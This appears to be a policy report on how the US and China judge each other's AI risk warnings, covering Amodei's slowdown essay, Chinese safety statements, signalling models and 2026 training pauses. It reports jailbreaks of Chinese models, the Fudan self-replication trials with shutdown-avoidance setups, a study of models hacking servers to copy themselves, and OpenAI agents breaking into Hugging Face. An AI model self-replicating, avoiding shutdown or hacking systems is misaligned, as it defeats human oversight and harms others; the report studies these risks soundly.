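Hostility to the United States is the simplest explanation of the replies, and it surely played a part. Chinese survey respondents put little trust in the American government on AI even when they aren't shown a proposal. But Beijing published a framework naming the same danger on the day it condemned the speech about it, which it probably wouldn't have done if hostility were the whole explanation. Hostility may have had a narrower effect, making commentators doubt the motive and expect the remedy to be unfair.

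The demands against China account for this pattern better. A government that reads a warning about a shared danger, followed by a request to restrict its own supply of chips, has reason to object to the request even if the danger is real. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that in 2021 and 2022 American concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to concern about China, and then led to the export controls of October 2022. Chinese officials had therefore already seen one discussion of AI risk end in restrictions on their country.

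If the demands caused the distrust, Chinese readers should respond better to the same warning without them. Xiao's article gives this some support. It relies on the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The article accepts the report's concerns about cyberattacks and biology without questioning anyone's motives. However, the lack of demands wasn't the only difference between this warning and Amodei's, because Bengio's group doesn't sell a leading model or compete with Chinese companies. Xiao also already favoured cooperation.

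Altman and Musk are a slightly closer comparison. TVN24 notes that they backed the slowdown in general terms and did not comment on the demands about China. China Daily still treated their statements and Amodei's as one "coordinated play". This suggests that a warning without the demands may still be distrusted if the speaker is an American front-runner. The evidence is weak because both men had just endorsed an essay that contained the demands.

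In May, Anthropic supported discussing safety with Chinese experts and wrote that a large American lead would help those discussions. A lead might help by convincing Chinese officials that they could not win the race and should negotiate. But in September, Chinese commentators treated the wish for a lead as the main reason to doubt whoever expressed it. Drawing on a 2025 FP Analytics report, Bauschard adds the more dangerous possibility that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American companies before an overwhelming lead became permanent.

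Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but in the passage on China he seems to assume that AI will obey whichever state owns it. A suspicious reader could conclude from this that the warning was insincere. The contradiction is only partial, because a person can fear both outcomes, and in the same passage Amodei expects Chinese projects either to lose control of their systems or to keep control and dominate others. But he also assumes that American companies are carefully preventing such a loss of control, a few paragraphs after describing how they have failed to do so.

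A combination of causes could explain the replies to Amodei's essay. The perceived American lead suggested a motive for the warning, the demands caused resentment, and hostility made the least charitable interpretation easier to believe. Because the essay contained or triggered all three at once, nobody can tell from this case how much each one mattered.

### The same distrust at home

Some Americans distrusted Amodei for nearly the same reasons. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial pressure could make serious harms from AI worse, and welcomed his saying so. But Karpf thought that Amodei's moral concerns could never be aligned with his self-interest, and observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering. Like Beijing, Karpf largely accepted the danger but doubted that the person warning of it should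 decide what to do about it, and rivalry between states can't explain Karpf's distrust.

Chinese commentators also linked the essay to Anthropic's IPO. Global Times noted that it appeared the day after Reuters disclosed the company's plan to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang suggested that Anthropic could present any slowdown in its growth as responsible leadership. The motive is less clear than the timing suggests. Shares in AI companies fell after the warnings, which a company about to sell $100 billion of its own shares would not obviously want.

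Global Times also quoted David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was seeking rules to protect itself. Quoting him helped the newspaper show that an American shared its suspicion. But Sacks had his own interests. Huxiu describes him as a long-time venture capitalist and explains that investors like him need new companies to invest in, which strict safety rules might keep out of the market.

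President Trump's response went further than Beijing's. He likened the people warning about AI to "very negative forces" and predicted that the scenarios they described would not happen. He also called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. That question could be used to argue either that the leaders expected to profit from the rules or that such an unusual request deserved to be taken seriously.

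The two governments responded like this:

| | The danger | The proposed slowdown | The speaker's motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Named in its own framework | Criticised by state media | Doubted by state media |
| President Trump | Dismissed as a hoax | Rejected | Doubted |

Trump, the president of Amodei's own country, was thus more dismissive of the danger than the Chinese government was. He believed that the United States was ahead and wanted to keep it there, so he stood to lose from a slowdown, much as European chemical companies stood to lose from limits on CFCs. TVN24 also cites the Guardian's view that Trump is particularly sensitive to the stock market. In this case, a listener's potential losses from agreeing with a warning seem to predict disbelief at least as well as nationality does.

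The comparison doesn't remove hostility altogether, because the Trump administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March after a dispute about military use of Claude. As The New Indian Express points out, that dispute also makes the charge of regulatory capture less plausible, since companies don't usually capture a government that is punishing them.

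### What a discounted warning costs

If the Americans slow down, what Beijing does will depend partly on whether it believes AI is dangerous. The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the prize for winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The article argues that Amodei assumes this outcome in his essay and proposes export controls to prevent it. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips.

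An invented example shows how distrust of the speaker could matter. Suppose that a lagging state values winning the race at 10 points and a catastrophe at −100, and gets 0 if it pauses when the leader does. It will race as long as it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%. Say it begins at 5% and hears a warning from the leader:

| How it regards the warning | Likelihood ratio | Chance of catastrophe after the warning | What it does |
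|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly credible | 3 | 14% | Pauses |
| Mostly self-serving | 1.5 | 7% | Races |

In the second case, the leader's demands may have slowed the laggard by denying it chips, but if they also made the warning less credible, they removed the laggard's reason to stop. A leader would have to judge which effect was larger. In his essay, Amodei doesn't seem to treat the loss of credibility as a drawback, at least in the passages that the essay's critics discuss.

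Ma Jihua predicted on 16 September that "no company will actually slow down". At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include safety tests that could block a model's release and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

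If the announcement is accurate, Ma was wrong about at least one company. A six-week delay is a substantial share of a seven-month lead, about a fifth, though outsiders had only Amodei's word for the reason. American critics, including members of Congress who wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, thought his new proposals did too little. For Chinese readers, the essay still linked AI's danger to the rivalry with China, since Amodei ruled out a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

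## How the United States has received Chinese statements on AI safety

Chinese scientists and officials had been warning about advanced AI for years before Amodei's essay. Americans had to judge warnings from a rival that was behind them by most measures, the reverse of Beijing's problem. They have interpreted these warnings very differently, partly because they were listening to different people. A computer scientist in Beijing, a company that sells models and a vice premier may all say that AI could escape human control, but they know different things and have different things to gain.

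### Scientists, companies and the state

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later, he told Yicai Global that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, comes with no theoretical guarantees (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call him one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

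Yao also signed three statements of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* includes a joint statement by such a group, which recommends that governments require people to register any model above a certain capability, including open-source copies. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so this rule would burden Chinese companies at least as much as American ones.

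Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he joined Senator Bernie Sanders on a panel and said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

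Chinese academics often advise senior leaders, and both men have standing with the government. Xi Jinping has written Yao a public letter of praise, and Zeng sits on a government committee on AI. But Yao and Zeng use much starker language than Chinese officials do.

Chinese companies have mostly made promises rather than given warnings. Around the start of 2025, 17 firms (16 according to another Carnegie paper), including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that an industry group drew up under a ministry's guidance. The commitments resemble those that developers from several countries made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, have written a framework for managing severe risks, and that Concordia has evaluated more than 20 models against it.

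MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects what the state has said:

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | People must keep the ability to press "the stop button" |
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry | Countries should discuss an international institution, within the UN, to govern AI |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | Reckless competition between countries is an obvious danger that they are ignoring |
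| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | Countries should agree on a global framework as soon as possible |
| July 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Countries must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control" |

These officials want rules, institutions and monitoring. None of them asks anyone to stop training models.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, made its debut in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and said that it had government support. In a document shared at the launch, the association's proposals included:

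- making the United Nations the central place for governments to negotiate about AI;
- agreeing on red lines, and on early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks;
- keeping the world informed about the most advanced systems and able to curb dangerous ones;
- having leading countries help others to govern AI.

In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's AI safety institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA doesn't test Chinese models, although some of its members do. Its English name puts safety before development, but the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues conclude that it exists mainly to represent China abroad.

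### Sincere concern or a bid for standing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian group whose leaders argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. It reads the Chinese statements as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. Almost everything it cites is a speech, a declaration or a signature, and a government gives up little by praising global rules. The nearest thing to a commitment is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI also wants Washington to seek an international agreement, so it has an interest in showing that China would take part.

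Singer and colleagues think the scientists behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried, but that the government probably supports the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions. The scientists' record supports the first judgment. Concern about catastrophic risks had spread among Chinese technical experts by the late 2010s, well before foreign summits gave them a reason to express it, and Yao gave his starkest warning in Shanghai. The judgment about the government may be a little too cynical. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for technical monitoring and emergency response.

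Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, makes the fullest case that talk of AI safety serves China's international standing. He points out that China's 2017 AI plan named greater international status as the technology's main benefit, ahead of security and growth. His best evidence is a direct statement of motive. In a commentary published with a safety framework from China's internet regulator, experts wrote that the framework would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

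Colville's team also used an old trick to get two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, to explain how to make drugs and weapons. This took about five minutes, while Britain's AI Security Institute has reported needing up to seven hours to break the safeguards of some models. OpenAI had blocked the same trick long before and closed the team's accounts after one attempt.

The test shows that these companies had weak protection against misuse, but it is much poorer evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. The fact that OpenAI had better safeguards than DeepSeek doesn't prove that the US government worries more about AI than the Chinese government does. A government that both feared AI and wanted foreign respect would have good reason to publish the same framework.

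### What China enforces at home

People who trust Chinese statements often point to Chinese law. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society in New York, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that China regulates AI more than Europe does. By his count, China's internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release. He adds that developers are liable for harm their models cause, and China restricts addictive content and virtual girlfriends and boyfriends.

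*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the country's AI rules from controls on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 to compulsory labels for AI-generated content in September 2025. Chinese companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, but the regulator's audits concentrated on how models answered politically sensitive questions. These rules show that Beijing will burden its own companies to keep control of information, but not that it would do so to keep control of AI. By mid-2025, China had not required rigorous testing of its most capable models for catastrophic risks.

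Singer and Sheehan argue that China tightens its rules when it feels technologically strong and loosens them when it feels weak:

| Period | How China saw its own AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | Strict control of technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Softer rules, to help companies catch up |
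| From early 2025 | Back at the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 | Some new controls, tempered by a weak economy |

One interpretation is that the Chinese government becomes more willing to restrain its companies as it closes the technological gap with the United States. But China's economy and technological confidence rose and fell together until 2025, so it is unclear which of them changed policy before then. The pattern also concerns government control of companies in general, rather than AI safety in particular. The safety commitments and CnAISDA became public at about the time DeepSeek released R1, but Zeng had shown a slide naming a Chinese safety network at the United Nations in September 2024, so R1 can't have prompted the idea of such a network.

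### The suspicion of a plan to slow America

A more hostile reading is that China warns about AI so that the United States will slow down while China carries on. The excerpts from an American military report on Soviet microwave limits contain the same suspicion. It is hard to find a named American who makes this charge about Chinese warnings on AI. Prominent people in the industry usually say instead that China would not slow down if the United States did. Graylin recalls an interview in which Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the British head of Google DeepMind, both said this. Someone can hold that view and still think that Chinese scientists' warnings are sincere.

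The best evidence that China's warnings are a ruse is probably their timing. In July 2023 Chinese regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI after companies and academics objected. Three months later, while China still believed it was behind, its foreign ministry proposed global governance of AI. A suspicious American could conclude that Beijing wanted loose rules for itself and tight ones for the leader. CnAISDA also wants to keep the world informed about the most advanced systems, which would expose American companies more than Chinese ones, and the pause that Zeng endorsed in 2023 would mostly have bound American companies.

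But many Westerners signed the same letter as Zeng, and the Chinese warnings don't follow China's position in the race very closely. In 2021, when many in the Communist Party thought China had largely caught up, a set of official ethical norms called for AI to stay under human control. Chinese leaders went on warning after R1 restored their confidence. If the warnings were a tactic for slowing the United States, they should have become less useful by then, although China was still behind on most measures and may have wanted to continue them.

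### The Fudan self-replication paper

In December 2024, four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Outsiders could examine this claim in detail. Many statements on AI safety treat this ability as a red line, because people may struggle to shut down a system that can copy itself. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models and reported the lowest level of risk.

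The team chose Llama 3.1 70B, from the American company Meta, and Qwen2.5 72B, from Alibaba. Both were weaker than the leading models of the time, but anyone could download them, and the experiment depended on that. A copy of a system that relies on OpenAI's servers would stop working if OpenAI switched those servers off. Each model worked through a program that let it type commands on a computer and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. A trial went like this:

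1. The researchers put the model and the program's code in a folder on the computer and started the system there.
2. They told it to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device".
3. They left it alone until it reported that it had finished.
4. They checked whether a separate, working copy was running, and then reset the computer.

The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five of ten. Neither refused. In three trials the Llama system didn't work out how to replicate, sometimes starting a dummy server in place of the model. In one failed trial a system shut down its own model by mistake. With only ten trials each, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to almost 100% for Qwen and from 19% to 81% for Llama. That uncertainty hardly affects the claim that the systems could replicate at all.

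The researchers also demonstrated "shutdown avoidance" and "chain of replication", which were less alarming than they sound. For the first, they added code that detected a shutdown signal and ordered the system to replicate before it was shut down. For the second, they told the system to pass the same instruction on to its copy. Neither shows an AI system deciding to protect itself. The researchers nonetheless warned that such systems could form "an AI species" and collude against people, and they called for international cooperation.

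Some Western readers thought the result added little. The researcher David Manheim wrote in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an online discussion with the same title as the paper, that it should not change the mind of "anyone paying attention", though it might be useful for reaching people who dismissed such abilities as science fiction. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and these AI systems already had all the files they needed. The main trials left out the harder parts of an escape, such as breaking into other computers, paying for computing power and avoiding detection.

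Others took the work more seriously. The project's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, quotes Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He thought self-replicating AI brought a new dynamic to technological evolution and should be handled with care. The website naturally features favourable opinions.

In March 2025 a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, claimed to be the first to test self-replication as a whole task rather than in separate parts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates 2025 work by Pan and others as "weakly plausible" evidence that AI can replicate on its own. The reviewers also considered a study by Black and others, which tested many of the necessary skills one at a time and found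 that models fell short. The reviewers judged that neither study had shown sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles.

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that several models had broken into vulnerable servers and installed working copies of themselves, which then did the same to new targets. Starting from a single prompt, a small Qwen model spread across four machines on three continents, exploiting a different weakness each time. These were test machines, but the experiment included the break-ins that the Fudan trials had lacked. The Fudan team had overstated its 2024 results, but within a year and a half other researchers had demonstrated a much fuller version of the ability it warned about.

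Manheim's objection was about how much the paper added, not about its authors' nationality. Other researchers could download both models and try the experiment themselves, so they had little need to trust Fudan University. The paper would also have been an odd way to slow the United States, since the more successful of its two systems ran on a Chinese model.

### How the capability gap enters

Americans who have written about Chinese AI safety mostly draw conclusions from China's technological lag other than that its warnings should be dismissed. An American could dismiss them as a tactic if they think China is close behind, or as irrelevant if they think it is far behind.

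Singer and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's success made Chinese views on safety more important, because a dangerous system might now appear first in a Chinese laboratory. Graylin also sees China's capability as a reason to listen to it. He puts the gap between the two countries at only 2 or 3% on benchmark tests, and takes this as a sign that regulation has done China little harm and that more of it would do the United States little harm too.

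The view that a lagging China hardly matters appears indirectly in a 2024 proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it, he wanted the United States to stay well ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Under this plan, Washington would need China's consent only after the American lead had left Beijing with little choice. But Aschenbrenner was describing the lead he wanted, not assessing whether Chinese warnings were true.

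The second Trump administration began by playing down warnings about AI safety from any source, so it had no need to judge whether Chinese warnings were sincere. At the Paris summit where CnAISDA made its debut, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

The Biden administration had been more willing to listen. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, it sent some of its most technical experts to talk about safety, but the Chinese delegation was more focused on foreign affairs and had other priorities, and the talks stalled. That gave American officials some reason to doubt that the Chinese scientists spoke for their government. Even so, Trump said after meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026 that they had discussed working together on AI, although China had come no closer to accepting a slowdown.

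### Whether China would slow down

Graylin calls the claim that China would keep going if the United States slowed down "complete BS". Besides Chinese regulation, his main evidence is that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips when Trump offered to let it buy them. He argues that a country racing to AGI would have accepted chips about twice as good as its own, but China preferred to build up its domestic chipmakers.

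China's refusal of the chips is weaker evidence that it isn't racing to AGI if a racing country might refuse them too. Suppose an American thinks it 60% likely that China is racing, and that a country not in the race would refuse the chips half the time. If a racing country would refuse them one time in ten, the refusal lowers that belief to 23%. If it would refuse three times in ten, because it expects a long race and fears that Washington will cut off its supply, the belief falls only to 47%.

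Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China isn't racing to build AGI, and that most of its influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. In their view, the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, has said that "America loses" if the government doesn't meet requests such as access to copyrighted data. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

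Most of this evidence is about whether China is racing to AGI, and a country that isn't racing may still be unwilling to slow down. Graylin says that Chinese regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much". That is encouraging for Americans who want similar rules, but it isn't evidence that Beijing would accept rules that did slow its companies.

There is also some direct evidence that China would be reluctant to slow down. Its government wants AI to reach 70% penetration of the economy and society within a few years, and Singer and colleagues think its immediate priority is growth. Chinese state media criticised Amodei's proposed slowdown. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang later found that Chinese technology and policy specialists were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, much like their American counterparts.

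The claim that China will never slow down therefore goes well beyond what anyone knows about Chinese intentions. There is better evidence that Beijing would resist anything that hurt growth. A limit on training the most capable models might hurt growth less than Americans assume, because hospitals, factories and local governments could keep adopting existing models. There has been no sustained American slowdown, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to one. Rendall and colleagues add that if enough Americans act as though China is racing, China may feel that it has to race.

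## What makes a rival's warning believable

Almost everything that China and the United States have heard from each other about the dangers of AI has come in speeches, essays, declarations and safety frameworks. Most of this is *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by saying it, whether it is true or false. A speaker can also act on its warning in a way that hurts its own interests. Such an act is a *costly signal* if an insincere speaker would lose too much by imitating it.

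Cheap talk can inform a listener whose interests match the speaker's, because the speaker then has no reason to lie. Rivals' interests match only in part, so a rival may have reason to lie. Its warning is informative only if it is less likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true.

### What a cost does to a warning

In the updating rule, a sacrifice by the speaker makes a warning more believable by lowering *f*, the chance that the speaker would warn if there were no danger. The leader in the earlier example judges the danger correctly nine times in ten and has an even chance of being sincere. When its warnings require no sacrifice, they raise a listener's belief in the danger only from 20% to 30%.

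Now suppose the listener counts a warning only if the leader also pauses its own work. A sincere leader that sees a danger will do this. An insincere one will do it with probability *q*, whether or not the danger is real. With *c* for competence and *s* for sincerity, as before,

**h = s·c + (1 − s)·q** and **f = s·(1 − c) + (1 − s)·q**

| Chance that an insincere leader pauses (*q*) | h | f | Belief after warning and pause | Belief if the leader does neither |
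|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 37% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 56% | 12% |
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 69% | 13% |

The cost lowers *h* too, because insincere leaders no longer happen to warn of real dangers, but it lowers *f* by a larger proportion. It also makes inaction less reassuring, because an insincere leader may keep quiet about a real danger to avoid the cost.

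When a leader pauses its own technology to back up a warning, who would accept the loss matters more than its size. Suppose any leader gains 5 points if its warning slows a rival, and a sincere leader also expects a pause to save it 10 points of harm from its own technology. Both kinds of leader would give up 3 points to pause, so accepting that loss doesn't show sincerity. Only the sincere leader would give up 8. Neither would give up 20, so a listener who demands that much will never hear a credible warning.

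### Showing that a lead will not become a threat

When a state that leads in a technology asks its rivals to slow down, it is also asking them to accept its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A state that intends to break this kind of promise is willing to sacrifice more to be believed than a state that intends to keep it.

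The paper models two states. The first is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the second state then decides whether to attack before the first gains an overwhelming advantage. Suppose each state would lose 10 points in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage. A restrained state would spend up to 10 points to avoid war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 60, because avoiding war would also let it gain the 50. The second state therefore can't tell which type it faces from how much money the first spends up front.

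A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its promise can make the promise believable. If the penalty is at least 50 points, even an aggressive state gains nothing by breaking its word, so the second state can trust the promise without knowing which kind of state it faces.

The penalty for breaking the promise has to remain painful after AI has made the state far richer and stronger, and the promise has to hold when leaders change. In the model, the second state holds back only if the chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive is no higher than the harm of war divided by the harm of being dominated. If war does 10 points of harm and domination does 100, the second state attacks when that chance is above 10%.

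The paper's main proposals run from ordinary policy to speculative technology:

| Step | What it would cost the United States | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises to respect other states' sovereignty | Its reputation, if it breaks them | A dominant state may not need a good reputation, and voters may not punish the betrayal |
| Rules on sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave | Developers' time | Training doesn't reliably make models obey |
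| Stronger congressional control over the use of force | Some presidential freedom | A strike by AI weapons could be too brief or too secret for the law to cover |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Some secrecy | The change may suggest that new weapons are coming |
| AI chips placed in a country that could seize them | The chips, if it breaks its promise | Powerful AI could make the loss trivial, or help it take the chips back |
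| Weapons that can fire only after an attack | The option of using them to strike first | Either side could deceive the sensors, and the United States could keep other weapons |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after an American first strike | Those assets, perhaps by mistake | An adversary could fake the trigger |
| AI that cannot or will not help to dominate other states | Civilian research that also has military uses | Adversaries can't rule out hidden models |

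The easier steps for showing restraint are weak, and the stronger ones need technology that doesn't exist or sacrifices that Washington is very unlikely to accept today. *Demonstrating Restraint* is more optimistic about realistic cases, in which an adversary doubts that AI could give anyone an overwhelming advantage. Suppose the adversary sees a 50% chance that AI could give such an advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that Washington would then abuse its position. The combined risk is 15%, above the 10% at which the adversary would attack. A few modest steps that cut the chance of abuse to 30% would lower the combined risk to 9%.

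These steps address American intentions. If Beijing believed the United States would show restraint, it would have less reason to treat a joint slowdown as a trap, but no more reason to think that AI could escape human control.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI took several costly steps after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, lists what the company had held back:

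- It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
- It had stopped many other uses of Astra inside the company until it could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. One was that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also describes the pause as partial, covering "some aspects" of training. Two weeks is at most about 7% of a seven-month lead over China.

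OpenAI might have paused even if it privately thought warnings about AI were exaggerated, because its agents had just broken into another company and it had to secure its systems to prevent a second break-in. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI feared another break-in, but weaker evidence that it feared the kind of disaster Amodei later described.

OpenAI recovered much of what it had given up by delaying Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company still planned to release the model, and suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new security requirements were in place, though the company kept holding back some smaller experiments. It released Astra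 in early September. A listener in Beijing could see a delay that ends in a release within a month as ordinary preparation.

OpenAI may also have had a political motive for slowing the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was working out how to evaluate models before release and had briefed companies that week on a framework that left key terms undefined. A company in that position might hope that public restraint would earn it lighter rules. OpenAI's announcements don't show that it reasoned this way, but a foreign government could not rule it out.

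Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks in training its next model was longer, but outsiders also had only the company's word for it. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each leading company differs because a company would give up privacy for as long as the evaluators stayed, and false claims would be riskier because the evaluators could contradict them.

| Act | Cost to the company | Could Beijing check it? | What else could explain it |
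|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | At most about 7% of a seven-month lead | No | Repairs after a break-in |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | At least ten days | No | Waiting for secure systems |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | No | Reassuring investors before its share sale |
| Outside evaluators | Privacy, and the risk of embarrassing findings | Only if it trusted the evaluators | Setting a standard that smaller competitors can't afford |

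The third column is the biggest weakness. Training takes place inside private data centres, and OpenAI apparently described its two-week pause after it was over. To check such a claim, a foreign government would need access to the company's records or a way to track what its chips were doing. It would also have to rule out secret training elsewhere, which *Demonstrating Restraint* describes as especially hard to verify.

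Evaluators could make an American warning more believable to Beijing if Beijing had a say in choosing them. European sponsors made the joint ozone assessment harder for European governments to dismiss, and Chinese evaluators might do the same for an American safety report. But an American company would be reluctant to let Chinese experts watch it build its best model.

### Proof that gives the capability away

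The most direct way to prove that a model can break into computer networks is to let a doubter watch it do so. The doubter then learns that such a model is possible and roughly how far ahead its builders are, and may pick up some of their methods. A state that leads in a dangerous technology may therefore have to choose between a warning that nobody believes and a demonstration that helps others catch up.

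OpenAI's announcement of 7 August had a mild form of this problem. To explain why it was worried, OpenAI had to report "significant advancements" in Astra's coding and hacking. A competitor could take that as a reason to be careful or as a target to beat. Similarly, if Washington tightened oversight of secret AI weapons to reassure its adversaries, it might convince them that such weapons were on the way.

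Describing a precaution is safer than sharing the evidence that it's needed. OpenAI explained in some detail how it now monitors its models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. A Chinese developer could copy this arrangement without learning how Astra attacks a network. But the description wouldn't persuade a developer who thought monitoring was unnecessary.

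The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Both sides already accepted that an accident would be a disaster, so neither had to prove it to the other. Some nuclear safety devices also suit cooperation because they don't weaken the state that uses them. A permissive action link, for example, is a lock that stops anyone from firing a weapon without authorisation. It restrains a rogue officer but leaves the government able to retaliate, so a state can want its enemy to have such locks.

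Cooperation also seems to have depended on people who knew one another. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. The programme built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists, and its subjects included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Terrorism was a convenient subject because the threat came from neither government. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a warning about criminals or terrorists using a model, whereas a warning about an American company's own system also gives China information about American power.

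The United States and China may have enough common ground on AI risks to start building trust. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents on AI, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. That makes the overlap somewhat better evidence of sincerity, since a government has less reason to write domestic rules to impress a rival. However, the researchers graded the overlap using their own judgment, and they finished before President Trump revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American material.

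### When better information makes a race more dangerous

A demonstration that makes a warning believable also tells a rival how close the race is, and that can increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues use their model of a technology race to work out when. It makes these assumptions:

- Each state has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
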